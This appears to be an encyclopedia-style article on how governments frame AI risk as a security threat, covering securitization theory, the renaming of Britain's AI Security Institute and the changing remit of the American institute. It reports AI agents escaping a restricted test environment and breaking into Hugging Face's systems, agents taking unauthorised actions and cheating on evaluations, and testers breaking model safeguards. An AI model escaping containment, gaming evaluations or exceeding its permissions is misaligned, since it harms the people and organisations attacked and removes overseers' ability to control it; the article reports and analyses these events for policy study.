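# National-security framings of AI risk in government

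## What changes when AI risk is described as a security threat

A national-security framing of AI risk presents the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence as threats to a state, its citizens or its infrastructure, and so as work for intelligence services, defence ministries and cyber agencies. Such framings spread through governments after 2023. Before that, scientists and company heads who warned politicians about advanced AI had mostly described a danger to the human species. Their best-known text is a one-sentence statement published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and signed by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, among others. It said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and put that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells,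 2025) reprints the statement among 25 texts collected to study how Americans talk about AI and security. Official language soon moved away from extinction risk. In February 2025, for example, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

### One hazard, three descriptions

A framing is a choice about which parts of a problem to present. Three framings recur in government discussions of AI, and they lead to different answers to the same four questions.

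| | Existential framing | Security framing | Competition framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is in danger? | Humanity, often including people not yet born | A state, its citizens and its infrastructure | A country's lead over its rivals, and the power that goes with it |
| From whom or what? | AI systems themselves, and the haste of their builders | Hostile states, terrorists, criminals, and AI systems that escape control | A rival power that gets there first |
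| What follows? | Joint limits, treaties, perhaps a pause | Testing, secure networks, classified briefings | Faster development, export controls, fewer rules at home |
| Which ministry acts? | Heads of government and foreign ministries, often through the UN | Interior and defence ministries, intelligence and cyber agencies | Defence, trade and industry ministries |

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents (programs that plan and act on their own) when they escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

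Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist and Turing Award winner, framed AI risk as existential in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* (2026). He placed the danger above any "personal, commercial, or national interest" and appealed to "generations to come".

A cyber agency would tell the story differently, and so in part did the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel, 40 experts whom the UN General Assembly appointed, drew as its immediate lesson that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. Common Dreams, in *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* (2026), quotes the panel's list of the layers that failed: network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response. In this version the urgent matter is which hospital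 or bank could be next, and who is on duty when it happens. (The panel's graver worry, that training gives agents goals of their own, fits the existential reading better.)

An official who thinks in terms of competition could accept all these facts and still worry mostly about losing the lead to China. If the laboratory stops work to investigate, a Chinese developer gains the months that it loses. If the escaped system's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) end up in Beijing, the lead is gone. A warning is race-compatible if a listener can believe it and still decide that his own country should go faster. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how, once policymakers equate leadership in AI with national security, a choice about regulation becomes a question of national survival, and the case against rules becomes very hard to resist.

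Real documents combine different kinds of security threat. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), for instance, covers strategic competition, terrorism and loss of control in one chapter on national security. A reader who agrees with that chapter may be endorsing several quite different policies.

### Why a minister can leave out future generations

The existential framing has often relied on a moral argument about future people. The argument is that survivors can rebuild after a disaster that kills nearly everyone, while a disaster that kills everyone also prevents all later lives. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, date the concept of existential risk to the early twenty-first century and cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

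The value of reducing extinction risk depends heavily on whether future generations count. Suppose that a policy lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a thousand. If only the roughly eight billion people now alive count, the policy saves eight million lives in expectation. That is a lot, but other uses of public money might compete with it. If a surviving humanity would go on to have a hundred times as many descendants, and they count too, the same policy saves another 800 million lives in expectation, and hardly any present-day problem comes close. Extinction would be bad even without counting descendants, but advocates needed to count them to show why a small chance of extinction should come before harms that are certain and already here. In *Existential security* (2020), the political scientist Nathan Sears proposed a security doctrine that took the same long view, with humankind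 as the thing to protect and an "intergenerational timeframe".

A minister who accepts the security framing can act on his duty to citizens who are alive now. He need only believe that an escaped AI system could damage something he is responsible for, perhaps while he is still in office. He does not have to decide whether people who might exist in the future have moral claims, or believe that extinction is likely. Bengio has presented the risk in this way himself. In an interview that The Straits Times printed as *'Godfather of AI' says humanity is 'losing control' of the technology* (2026), he called the destruction of humanity "an extreme" and added that even the shutdown of a banking system would be "still very, very serious".

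When AI risk is described as a security threat, a minister's reasons to act extend only as far as his duty to protect his own country's citizens. He has little reason to act on a danger that falls mainly on foreigners or on people born in 2100. Extinction would also kill his own citizens, so the security framing and a framing concerned with all of humanity recommend much the same policies when extinction looks close. Their recommendations diverge when it looks remote.

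### Securitization: who speaks, and who has to agree

In a 1998 book, Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out a theory of securitization, the process by which an issue comes to count as a threat to survival that justifies exceptional measures. In Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's account, a speaker with some authority declares that something valued, the referent object, faces an existential threat. If an audience accepts the claim, the speaker may go beyond normal politics, for example by acting in secret or setting aside the usual procedures. The meaning of "existential" is broader here than in the existential framing of AI, because the referent object can be a state or a way of life as well as humanity.

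On this account, no issue is inherently a security issue. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a comparison of American, European and Chinese texts on AI, describes security as a status that political actors construct. A high death toll alone does not give an issue that status. Road crashes in the United States killed more than ten times as many people in 2001 as the attacks of 11 September did, but only the attacks led to detention without trial. The theory does not address whether a given danger is real, since a securitization succeeds when a portrayal persuades people, whether or not it is true.

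Describing something as a security threat works only if the audience accepts the claim. *High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) gives the example of American claims that Europe's reliance on Chinese AI hardware is a security threat. These succeed only if European firms, publics and policymakers come to believe them, and those with good experience of the hardware may not. The 2023 extinction statement had prominent signatories and warned of a threat to all of humanity, but the response has been uneven. President Trump, whose agreement would matter more than most, dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes" on 14 September 2026, as The Straits Times reported, while the president of the European Commission offered to invite the largest laboratories for talks about their pace.

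Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells count the 2023 statement as a full securitizing move because it combines extinction, urgency and a comparison with nuclear war. That seems slightly generous, since the statement proposes no measures, exceptional or ordinary, and a government could endorse it without changing anything.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also distinguish between a threat logic and a risk logic, and this distinction is more useful for judging policy. Under a threat logic, officials identify an enemy and defend against it, with whatever secrecy and freedom of action that takes. Under a risk logic, they look for conditions that might lead to harm, then take precautions and set safety margins. Much of what governments have asked of AI developers requires no emergency. President Biden's 2023 executive order, for example, required developers of very large models to report on their training and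 test results, and drug makers and aircraft builders have similar duties. But Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think that a regime in which the state registers, monitors and controls every system above some level of capability would probably require securitization first.

The choice of ministry also matters because it can affect who makes decisions about AI and whom they answer to. Scholars of international relations separate "high politics", which concerns national survival, from the "low politics" of trade and technical rules. Max adopts the view that politicians draw this line, and applies it to AI. When AI is treated as low politics, many firms, engineers and regulators deal with each other over concrete problems, and developers answer to regulators and the public. When it is treated as high politics, a small group decides, often in secret, and answers to the state.

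### Protecting the nation or protecting humanity

In a 2023 thesis, Sears used the same theory to ask why great powers so often fail to act on dangers that could destroy them all. He distinguished two ways of securitizing such a danger. In national securitization, leaders treat the nation as the thing to protect and turn to military strength, deterrence and the balance of power. In humanity macrosecuritization, they treat the danger as a threat to everyone, and the natural remedies are joint action and mutual restraint.

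The control of atomic energy shows the difference. After 1945, many of the scientists who had worked on the bomb argued that it endangered all countries alike and that no country should hold it alone. In 1946 the United States proposed a version of this to the United Nations. Under the proposal, known as the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have run or supervised all dangerous atomic work. The United States meant to keep its bombs until the controls were in place, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned first and would not give up its veto over punishment for violations. Each government came to see the other's advantage as the more immediate danger, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

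Sears compared ten cases, from atomic energy to biodiversity loss. Some were partial successes, among them the ozone layer, biological weapons and the spread of nuclear weapons, but the failures shared a pattern. As Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells summarise him, great powers may reach agreement where the humanity narrative prevails, but where the national narrative prevails, rivalry pushes them to put their own power before everybody's survival. Critics of proposals to race for superintelligence have since taken up this argument. In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (2024), Uchaev and Kvartalnov examine the atomic talks of the 1940s and the climate talks of 1987–1992. They conclude, more harshly than Sears, that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded so far, and they blame a system of sovereign states in which policymakers come to treat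 global threats as permanent.

It is debatable how widely this evidence applies. It covers only ten cases, and one of them is AI, which therefore cannot serve as an independent test. Cause and effect are also hard to separate. The United States and the Soviet Union had many reasons to distrust each other in 1946 regardless of their diplomats' language, and national language may have been more a result of the rivalry than a cause. Buzan and Wæver nonetheless offered a reason to expect the pattern, because humanity lacks the clear outsider against whom a nation can define itself.

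There is also a respectable case that national securitization can help everyone. In *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, Lewis-Jones (2025) distinguishes the survival of humanity from national security but notes that the two often intertwine, since a nation cannot survive the collapse of civilization. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point to biological weapons. States gave up their programmes for reasons of national interest and only later negotiated the convention that bans them. Similarly, a government that makes its AI companies guard their model weights against Chinese theft also keeps those models from terrorists. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that results depend more on what leaders name as the threat, and what they do about it, than on whether they speak for a nation or for humanity. A state that fears the AI system can discuss that danger with its rivals,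 while fear of the rivals themselves gives it a reason to develop AI faster.

### Loss of control, and why it differs from misuse

Much therefore depends on whether officials can recognise a danger that has no enemy behind it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review with advisers whom more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated, define loss of control as a scenario in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Three things would have to come together:

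- the system has capabilities that can undermine human control, such as concealing its behaviour or resisting shutdown;
- it has a propensity to use them in that way;
- people deploy it where it has the access and permissions to do harm.

National-security framings leave out a slower, "passive" loss of control, in which people hand over so many decisions to AI that control erodes without any system resisting. Experts disagree widely about the active kind, in which a system does resist. Some consider it implausible, and others take human extinction seriously as an outcome.

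Bengio and colleagues classify loss of control as a malfunction, separate from misuse, in which a person employs AI for fraud, cyberattacks or weapons. Security institutions know misuse well because it involves someone they can watch, deter or arrest. Loss of control originates in the system and in how its developer trained and contained it, so the remedies are measures taken at the laboratory: better training, monitoring, fewer permissions and the ability to switch the system off. The two categories can overlap, since a person could deliberately instruct a system to escape oversight. The Hugging Face breach also looked like a crime, although nobody had ordered it.

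Whether that breach counts as loss of control depends on the definition. Bengio and colleagues used evidence from before December 2025 and judged that systems then lacked the necessary capabilities. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses a wider definition, a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said that all three conditions had now occurred together in a real system. People did halt the attack, so it does not meet the stricter definition. Apollo Research, in *All Governances Papers*, found that definitions varied so much that it proposed three grades: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. The usual definitions all describe a system that acts against its operators' intentions while people cannot reliably correct or stop it. Without a shared definition of this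 kind, an official can call any software fault a loss of control, or reserve the term for catastrophes.

### What to ask of each case

Since 2023 the security framing has entered institutes, legislatures, defence contracts and summits, and the same questions help to judge it in each place. Whom did the speakers describe as threatened, and by whom or what? What did the speakers gain from it, whether access (hearings, briefings, staff, budgets, classified information or early use of models) or action (such as a law or a binding test)? What did the new description leave out or make harder, such as open publication of test results, attention to people outside the country, or an agreement with China?

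## The British AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute

Ministers changed the name and declared purpose of Britain's institute for testing advanced AI while insisting that its work would stay the same. The institute grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then the Conservative prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Sunak recalled them telling him that AI was advancing at a pace that surprised even them, with profound implications for government, jobs and national security. That year he set up a small team, the Frontier AI Taskforce. On 2 November, as a summit of world leaders on AI safety closed at Bletchley Park, he made it permanent as the AI Safety Institute. Its main job was to test new models before and after release to find out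 what harm they could do.

Labour won the general election of July 2024. On 14 February 2025 its technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Munich Security Conference, an annual gathering of defence and foreign-policy officials, that he was renaming the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

### The two remits compared

Ministers set out the institute's purpose in two UK government press releases, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* in 2023 and *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* in 2025.

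| | Launch, 2 November 2023 | Renaming, 14 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who benefits | The British people, partner countries and "future generations to come" | British citizens, and those of allies |
| Risks named | Bias, misinformation, and humanity losing control of AI completely | Chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud, child sexual abuse |
| Subjects ruled out | None | Bias and freedom of speech |
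| Partners named | The Alan Turing Institute (the national centre for data science), AI companies, the United States, Singapore | The Home Office, the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, the National Cyber Security Centre, the Laboratory for AI Security Research |
| New unit | The institute itself | A criminal misuse team |
| Wider aim | British leadership in AI safety | Public confidence, faster uptake of AI and economic growth |

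The biggest change was in the institute's partners. In 2023 the government had named a research centre and foreign governments, and in 2025 it named the Home Office, a defence laboratory and a cyber agency. The new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office to study, among other things, how abusers use AI to make images of child sexual abuse. The defence laboratory would help to assess "dual-use" capabilities, meaning scientific skills that can be used for weapons as well as medicine.

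The people the institute was supposed to serve also changed. Sunak's government had mentioned future generations, though as beneficiaries of AI rather than possible victims, while Kyle spoke of citizens and allies.

Kyle also promised continuity. "The work of the AI Security Institute won't change", he said, in a release that announced a "renewed focus" and ruled out two subjects. Both could be true only if the institute had never really worked on those subjects. Kyle took roughly that position ten days later in a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), saying that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". Meyer (2025) found evidence against it in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*. Sunak had asked the institute to look at social harms, and it had invited grant applications on AI that manipulates public opinion and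 on biased AI in transport and emergency services. These subjects were part of the institute's work, though they may never have been a large part.

### What Kyle said about losing control

Ministers had also dropped loss of control from the list of risks without announcing it. Every danger they named in the 2025 release was something people do with AI, so anyone relying only on that release would have concluded that the institute now dealt with misuse alone. Meyer drew this conclusion in an article first published at midnight London time, before Kyle had spoken in Munich, writing that the institute "no longer appears to be focusing on potential for AI running amok".

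A few hours later, Kyle gave a different account in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. He said the institute's scientists "want to understand how AI could undermine human control". In 2024, he said, AI models had for the first time answered sets of chemistry and biology questions at the level of someone with a doctorate, and the testers had found ways round the safeguards of every model they tried. He expected new risks from agents that complete tasks with little human instruction. Citing the first *International AI Safety Report*, led by Yoshua Bengio, he warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. He said that losing control of advanced systems, especially artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can), "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs".

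Kyle's remarks suggest that he had not given up on the subject, but he fitted it into the other two framings. He spoke of risks to "our people, their way of life", and to national sovereignty and stability. Near the beginning he rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists", although people whom politicians call doomsayers had been making his point about general intelligence for years. At the end he said that success depended on the democratic world rallying together "to maintain our leadership in AI", which made even his warning about catastrophe compatible with an AI race.

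On 24 February Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the House of Commons committee on science and technology, and repeated the warning about risks "from the models themselves" almost word for word. He added that the government did not yet know how large these risks were and could not ignore them. He left "catastrophic" and "at all costs" out of both the letter and that day's statement to Parliament. So defence officials abroad heard the strongest warning, Parliament received a milder one, and newspapers working from the press release got none. Perhaps his advisers thought fraud and child abuse were easier to explain to the public than artificial general intelligence.

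Kyle's letter also instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed", where "open" means that anyone can download the model. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had startled Western governments with an open model weeks earlier. In Munich, Kyle said that Britain would share the test results with its allies but could not discuss them publicly. This secrecy follows naturally from the security framing, since describing what a model can do may help an attacker. It also makes it harder for outside scientists, or for a country that is not an ally, to check the institute's findings.

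### New label, narrower mission, or signal to Washington

Ian Hogarth, who had chaired the team since its days as a taskforce, supported Kyle's claim that little had changed. "The Institute's focus from the start has been on security", he said in the 2025 release. There is decent evidence for this. The company heads who met Sunak in 2023 had talked about national security, and the taskforce had advisers from that field. The UK government's founding policy paper for the institute, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), already treated evaluations that bear on national security as a job for government. Yet in the foreword, ministers called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity", which borrows the language of a superpower contest but names no rival. Security was among the institute's purposes from the beginning, but Hogarth's sentence makes it sound like the only one.

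Critics thought the institute's mission had narrowed. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies the social effects of AI, told Meyer that the government appeared to be signalling that bias and discrimination were no longer a priority. He feared that harms ministers had promised to tackle through the institute would now go unaddressed. In his letter to Onwurah, Kyle partly answered this concern by saying that his department would deal with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports methods of reducing it, and through its work on AI assurance, which is meant to help organisations adopt AI responsibly. As he described them, neither involves testing the most advanced models before release, so the part of government best placed to examine those models early no longer covered bias.

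The institute continued to study manipulation, the other social harm of 2023, even though the renaming suggested it might not. It calls this research "human influence." In June 2026 it released a test of whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked. By October 2026 its home page featured its large study of how conversational AI persuades people, published in *Science*. Work on misinformation could evidently continue under a heading that attracted less political criticism.

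The other explanation for the new name is that it was a message to Washington. Meyer thought that Britain was aligning itself with President Trump. Days earlier it had joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. The choice of words fits his reading. In 2023 ministers had spoken of "misinformation", and in 2025 they said that the institute would not deal with "freedom of speech", which is how American conservatives, who regard much research on misinformation as censorship, would describe the same subject. Kyle also praised US companies for taking the lead on security risks, and he assured his Munich audience that testing was "not a barrier to market access". As recently as 29 January, in an earlier letter to Onwurah, he had written of steps to ensure "AI safety". This evidence is circumstantial, but a message to Washington would explain the timing and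 phrasing better than a change in the science would.

The release that announced the new name also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore how its AI model, Claude, could improve public services. A separate government unit had negotiated the agreement, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in the release that the company would continue to work closely with the AI Security Institute. This closeness troubled the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the large technology companies.

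Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, worried that the AI Security Institute would apply piecemeal or superficial scrutiny "under the banner of security" and pass systems as fit for defence before they were ready. This concerned her more than the work the institute might stop doing. Its new partnership with the defence laboratory came as AI companies were bringing their models into national-security work. She argued that these models are themselves a security risk, because attackers can exploit their weaknesses and extract sensitive training data. She welcomed signs that the institute might investigate this risk, but she wanted evaluation to be independent and insulated from industry partnerships.

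Kyle's promise that testing would not keep any product off the market gives her fear some support, because tests that cannot block a product are easy to treat as a formality. But the insulation she asked for was hard to get, because the institute had no legal power to demand access to a model and so needed the goodwill of the companies it examined.

On balance, the renaming narrowed the institute's mission a little by removing bias as a topic, and otherwise changed the description of its work more than the tasks themselves. Readers can check the institute's later work to see whether loss of control was dropped only from the description or also from the tasks.

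### The work from 2025 to 2026

On 11 March 2025, less than a month after Munich, the AI Security Institute outlined its approach to technical solutions for "misuse and loss of control". In February 2026 it announced £27 million for 60 projects on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that their developers intend. This funding is strong evidence that the institute was still working on loss of control, because alignment research is mainly useful for preventing systems from acting against everyone's wishes, including their users'. It does little against ordinary misuse, since a system that faithfully follows instructions could also follow a criminal's.

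The institute justified this work in terms of security. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* describes AI as a great opportunity for Britain that also "introduces serious security risks", which must be addressed if the public is to trust it. The government and the institute continued to refer to safety, though. In June 2026 Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on advanced AI "safety and security", and the institute's home page still called for AI that is "safe, secure and beneficial".

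In December 2025, the AI Security Institute published the first broad account of its test results, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of testing in areas that its staff call critical to national security and public safety. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported that the testers had examined more than 30 models and found rapid gains in both cyber attack and cyber defence. In some parts of chemistry and biology, models far surpassed experts with doctorates. Safeguards took about 40 times as long to break as before, but the testers still broke all of them. Models were also getting better at the skills they would need to evade human control, though ministers stressed in the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that early signs of autonomy had appeared only in controlled experiments.

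The report qualifies Kyle's statement that Britain could not discuss its results. The institute published trends across many models, which seems a reasonable compromise because an attacker could learn little from them about any one model.

Ministers tended to focus on misuse when they used the institute's findings to warn the public. On 15 April 2026 Liz Kendall, who had succeeded Kyle, and Dan Jarvis, a minister in the Cabinet Office, wrote an open letter to business leaders. Kendall and Jarvis (2026), in *AI cyber threats*, explained that serious attacks had long depended on a few highly skilled criminals, and that AI models could now do much of the work that had required such skill. According to Computer Weekly, the letter drew on the institute's tests of Mythos, a new Anthropic model that had proved a substantial advance. The advice was sound, but it concerned criminals with better tools.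 In August 2026, by contrast, the institute reported on agents that had taken unauthorised actions. In October Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, described the institute's new technical guidance on weaknesses in how developers test their models during training.

The institute's funding, staff and influence rose markedly at the same time as the government adopted the security framing, though exact figures are hard to establish. The 2023 taskforce started with £100 million. In late November 2026 the government announced another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the previous spending review. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* gives these sums but not the institute's share of them. Kyle had told his Munich audience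 that Britain had the largest government team in the world working on AI capabilities and risks, and a Cabinet Office spokesperson later called the institute the best-funded of its kind, but both claims are the government's own.

The gain in influence is easier to document. The UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025) records that in August 2025 Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, began to split her time between the institute and Downing Street, reporting directly to Keir Starmer, Sunak's Labour successor. Leung told The Star that she lost sleep over how fast the technology moved compared with governments. After Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026, he gave Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible for AI safety, a seat at the Cabinet table.

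**Access to models.** In late 2024 the institute and its American counterpart jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Such arrangements continued under the new name but remained voluntary. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, and the leader of the Liberal Democrats raised this with Burnham in the Commons. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'* (2026) quotes the government's reply that the institute continued to collaborate with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a week earlier, before its public release. However, one company's cooperation does not make up for another's refusal if the untested model is the more dangerous.

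The institute used its access to OpenAI's models to test them on Zero Energy, a simulated computer network that its staff had spent five months building. The network belonged to a fictional company with valuable research to steal. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, both completed the attack. The newer model needed just over five hours and no human help, and the test was beaten the first time the institute used it. The simulation had no human defenders, and the models ran without the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work, so the result does not show that they could do the same to a well-defended bank. The institute nevertheless called the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because both models had carried out original security research of a kind its staff had not seen before.

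By this point the institute's work on cyber security had become difficult to separate from its work on loss of control. Zero Energy was designed as a cyber test, and a minister could cite it in another letter about criminals, but it also bears on loss of control. A system that can find its own way through an unfamiliar network could use the same skill to escape its operators, although the test does not show that it would try.

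### The directors' letter of November 2026

On 29 November 2026, two days before the institute published that result, its directors wrote to the prime minister about the second half. They published the letter the next day at Burnham's request. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) mainly concerns AI companies' use of AI to build their next models. If systems came to do this with little or no human involvement, each could design a more capable successor, a process known as recursive self-improvement. In a passage Burnham read to a parliamentary committee, the directors warned that, if nothing changed, AI systems might improve more quickly than people's means of supervising and controlling them, though they stressed that they were very unsure of this.

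Inc. Russia, a business news site, summarized the evidence in detail. It combined three years of the AI Security Institute's research with figures from companies and independent groups. In August 2026 Claude models did most of the work, under human supervision, in 26% of Anthropic's research tasks, up from less than 1% in February. The average OpenAI researcher was directing AI agents that did nearly six eight-hour working days' worth of work each day, up from about half a day's worth at the start of the year. Anthropic had not yet seen a fully autonomous process for developing a new model.

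The directors' argument did not depend on full automation. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, the company has to give some of the checking to other AI systems. A fault that these miss may be built into the next generation, which will help to build the one after. Outsiders would find such a fault hard to notice, because companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release and may never release some of them. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the directors added that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was "no reliable evidence" that they would be adequate for much more capable systems.

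They acknowledged weaknesses in this case. Much of the data came from developers' own assessments, and developers have commercial reasons to make their progress look impressive. Shortages of computing power and fresh training data could slow progress, as could AI systems' difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published alongside the letter, noted that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. It also linked automated research to the institute's older concerns about cyber-attacks and biological misuse, since the capabilities needed for both could arrive before anyone had time to measure them or prepare safeguards.

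Loss of control remained part of the institute's research after the renaming, even when ministers left it out of their announcements, and 21 months later it was the subject the directors chose to raise with the prime minister. Burnham responded by making human control of AI the central principle of his plans for Britain's G20 presidency and by setting up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs. Unlike Kyle in Munich, he spoke of what "humans" must retain and did not present the danger as one to Britain's way of life.

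It is harder to say how much the new name had to do with this. It may have protected the work at a time when the American government was hostile to talk of "safety", and partnerships with defence and cyber agencies may have made the institute's warnings more credible in Whitehall. But Burnham also had more immediate reasons to listen. In the week before the letter, an attack had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline, and he believed that AI had assisted it. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, the national cyber agency had also received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The institute might have got the same hearing that month under its old name.

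The institute's legal position had hardly changed. Labour's 2024 manifesto had promised binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful models, and LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) complained that more than a year later the government had not introduced a bill. It called for the institute to become the regulator. After the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, a committee of the UK Parliament asked ministers whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient and what duty companies had to report such incidents. By October, Taylor (2026) was asking in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether the institute was still fit for purpose, and describing how carefully it had to proceed as calls for regulation grew.

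In their letter, the directors promised draft standards within weeks on monitoring advanced models, openness about automated research, and managing risk. These standards would also be voluntary. Developers were still deciding for themselves how much danger was acceptable, and outsiders often could not check whether they kept to their own limits.

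## The American institute and the move to classified testing

The US government's AI institute has had three names in three years. Kamala Harris, then vice-president, announced the US AI Safety Institute in London on 1 November 2023, as the Bletchley summit opened. It was placed in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards and is not a regulator. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by November 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In June 2026, before the second change, Trump gave the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's secret networks, the job of deciding which new models are powerful enough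 for the government to examine before release.

### The remits side by side

In 2023 American officials used "safety" to cover almost any harm that AI might do to people. In her London speech, Harris acknowledged threats to humanity's existence, then asked whether the threat was not also existential for a pensioner who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm. *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Biden had signed two days earlier, took a similarly broad view. Its opening lists fraud, discrimination, disinformation and lost jobs before national security. Loss of control appears further down, where the order defines the models that most worried Biden's officials to include any that could use deception to evade human control or oversight.

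| | AI Safety Institute, 2023 | CAISI, June 2025 | CAISSI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | In the name, and the main purpose | Absent; the remit refers to "security" | As in 2025 |
| Risks to test for | Emerging risks and known harms in general | "Demonstrable risks", such as cyber-attacks, biological and chemical weapons | As in 2025 |
| Foreign models | Absent | Tests of adversaries' systems for capability, back doors and foreign influence | As in 2025 |
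| Loss of control | Absent from the launch announcement, present in Biden's order | Absent | Absent |
| Role abroad | Sharing research with allied institutes | Resisting "burdensome" foreign regulation, securing American dominance of standards | As in 2025 |

The current remit, on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, repeats the 2025 remit almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI", so the substantial change came in 2025. Lutnick announced that change as a move to a "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" body, in a statement that the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* page still lists. He also complained that censorship and regulation had for too long been used under the guise of national security. This was an odd complaint, because the remit he was giving the institute was based almost entirely on national security.

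"Demonstrable" looks like the most important word in the new remit. In June 2025 an official could reasonably have said that nobody had demonstrated a loss of control outside a laboratory. That became much harder to say after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The remit's list of risks begins with "such as", so the institute could add loss of control without new instructions. But the remit mentions "covert, malicious behavior" only in connection with adversaries' systems, so that wording doesn't cover an American model that hides what it is doing from its American developer.

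The institute's published work goes slightly beyond its remit. Its research blog, for example, has covered AI agents that cheat on evaluations, a behaviour that also concerns alignment researchers. Its public news in the summer of 2026 was an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

The security framing itself is not to blame for the missing subjects. Biden had already adopted it in October 2024, in a national security memorandum on AI. He told the institute to test at least two advanced models for their ability to help with cyber-attacks and with chemical and biological weapons, to act maliciously on their own, and to automate the development of other dangerous models. In the same memorandum, he told the NSA to build a capacity for classified tests of cyber capabilities. American officials had therefore described loss of control as a matter of national security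 before their successors shortened the list of subjects.

### Agreements without an announcement

Because the institute has no legal power over developers, it depends on agreements with them. Under those it made with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, it could examine major new models before and after their release. The agreements did not require anyone to publish the results, and they left out other leading developers, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out. (The Service is the non-partisan research staff of the US Congress.)

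In May 2026 the institute made further testing agreements, and the government then took down the web page announcing them. The removal makes it harder for legislators or journalists to hold either side to terms they cannot look up, although it does not end the agreements.

The Associated Press puts the institute's budget at about $10 million a year, which has to pay for tests of American and Chinese models, guidelines, work on standards and representation abroad. Good tests are expensive and go out of date quickly, as the British institute found with its simulated network. On this budget, the American institute can check some of what developers report but can hardly keep up with every developer by itself, so officials who wanted more testing had a practical reason to turn to the intelligence agencies.

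### Executive Order 14409, step by step

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump repealed Biden's order, which had required developers of very large models to report their test results. On 2 June 2026 he brought back a form of early government access with Executive Order 14409. The law firm Crowell & Moring thinks he was reacting to the cyber risks of the newest models (*White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). The order's full text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), sets out a five-step procedure.

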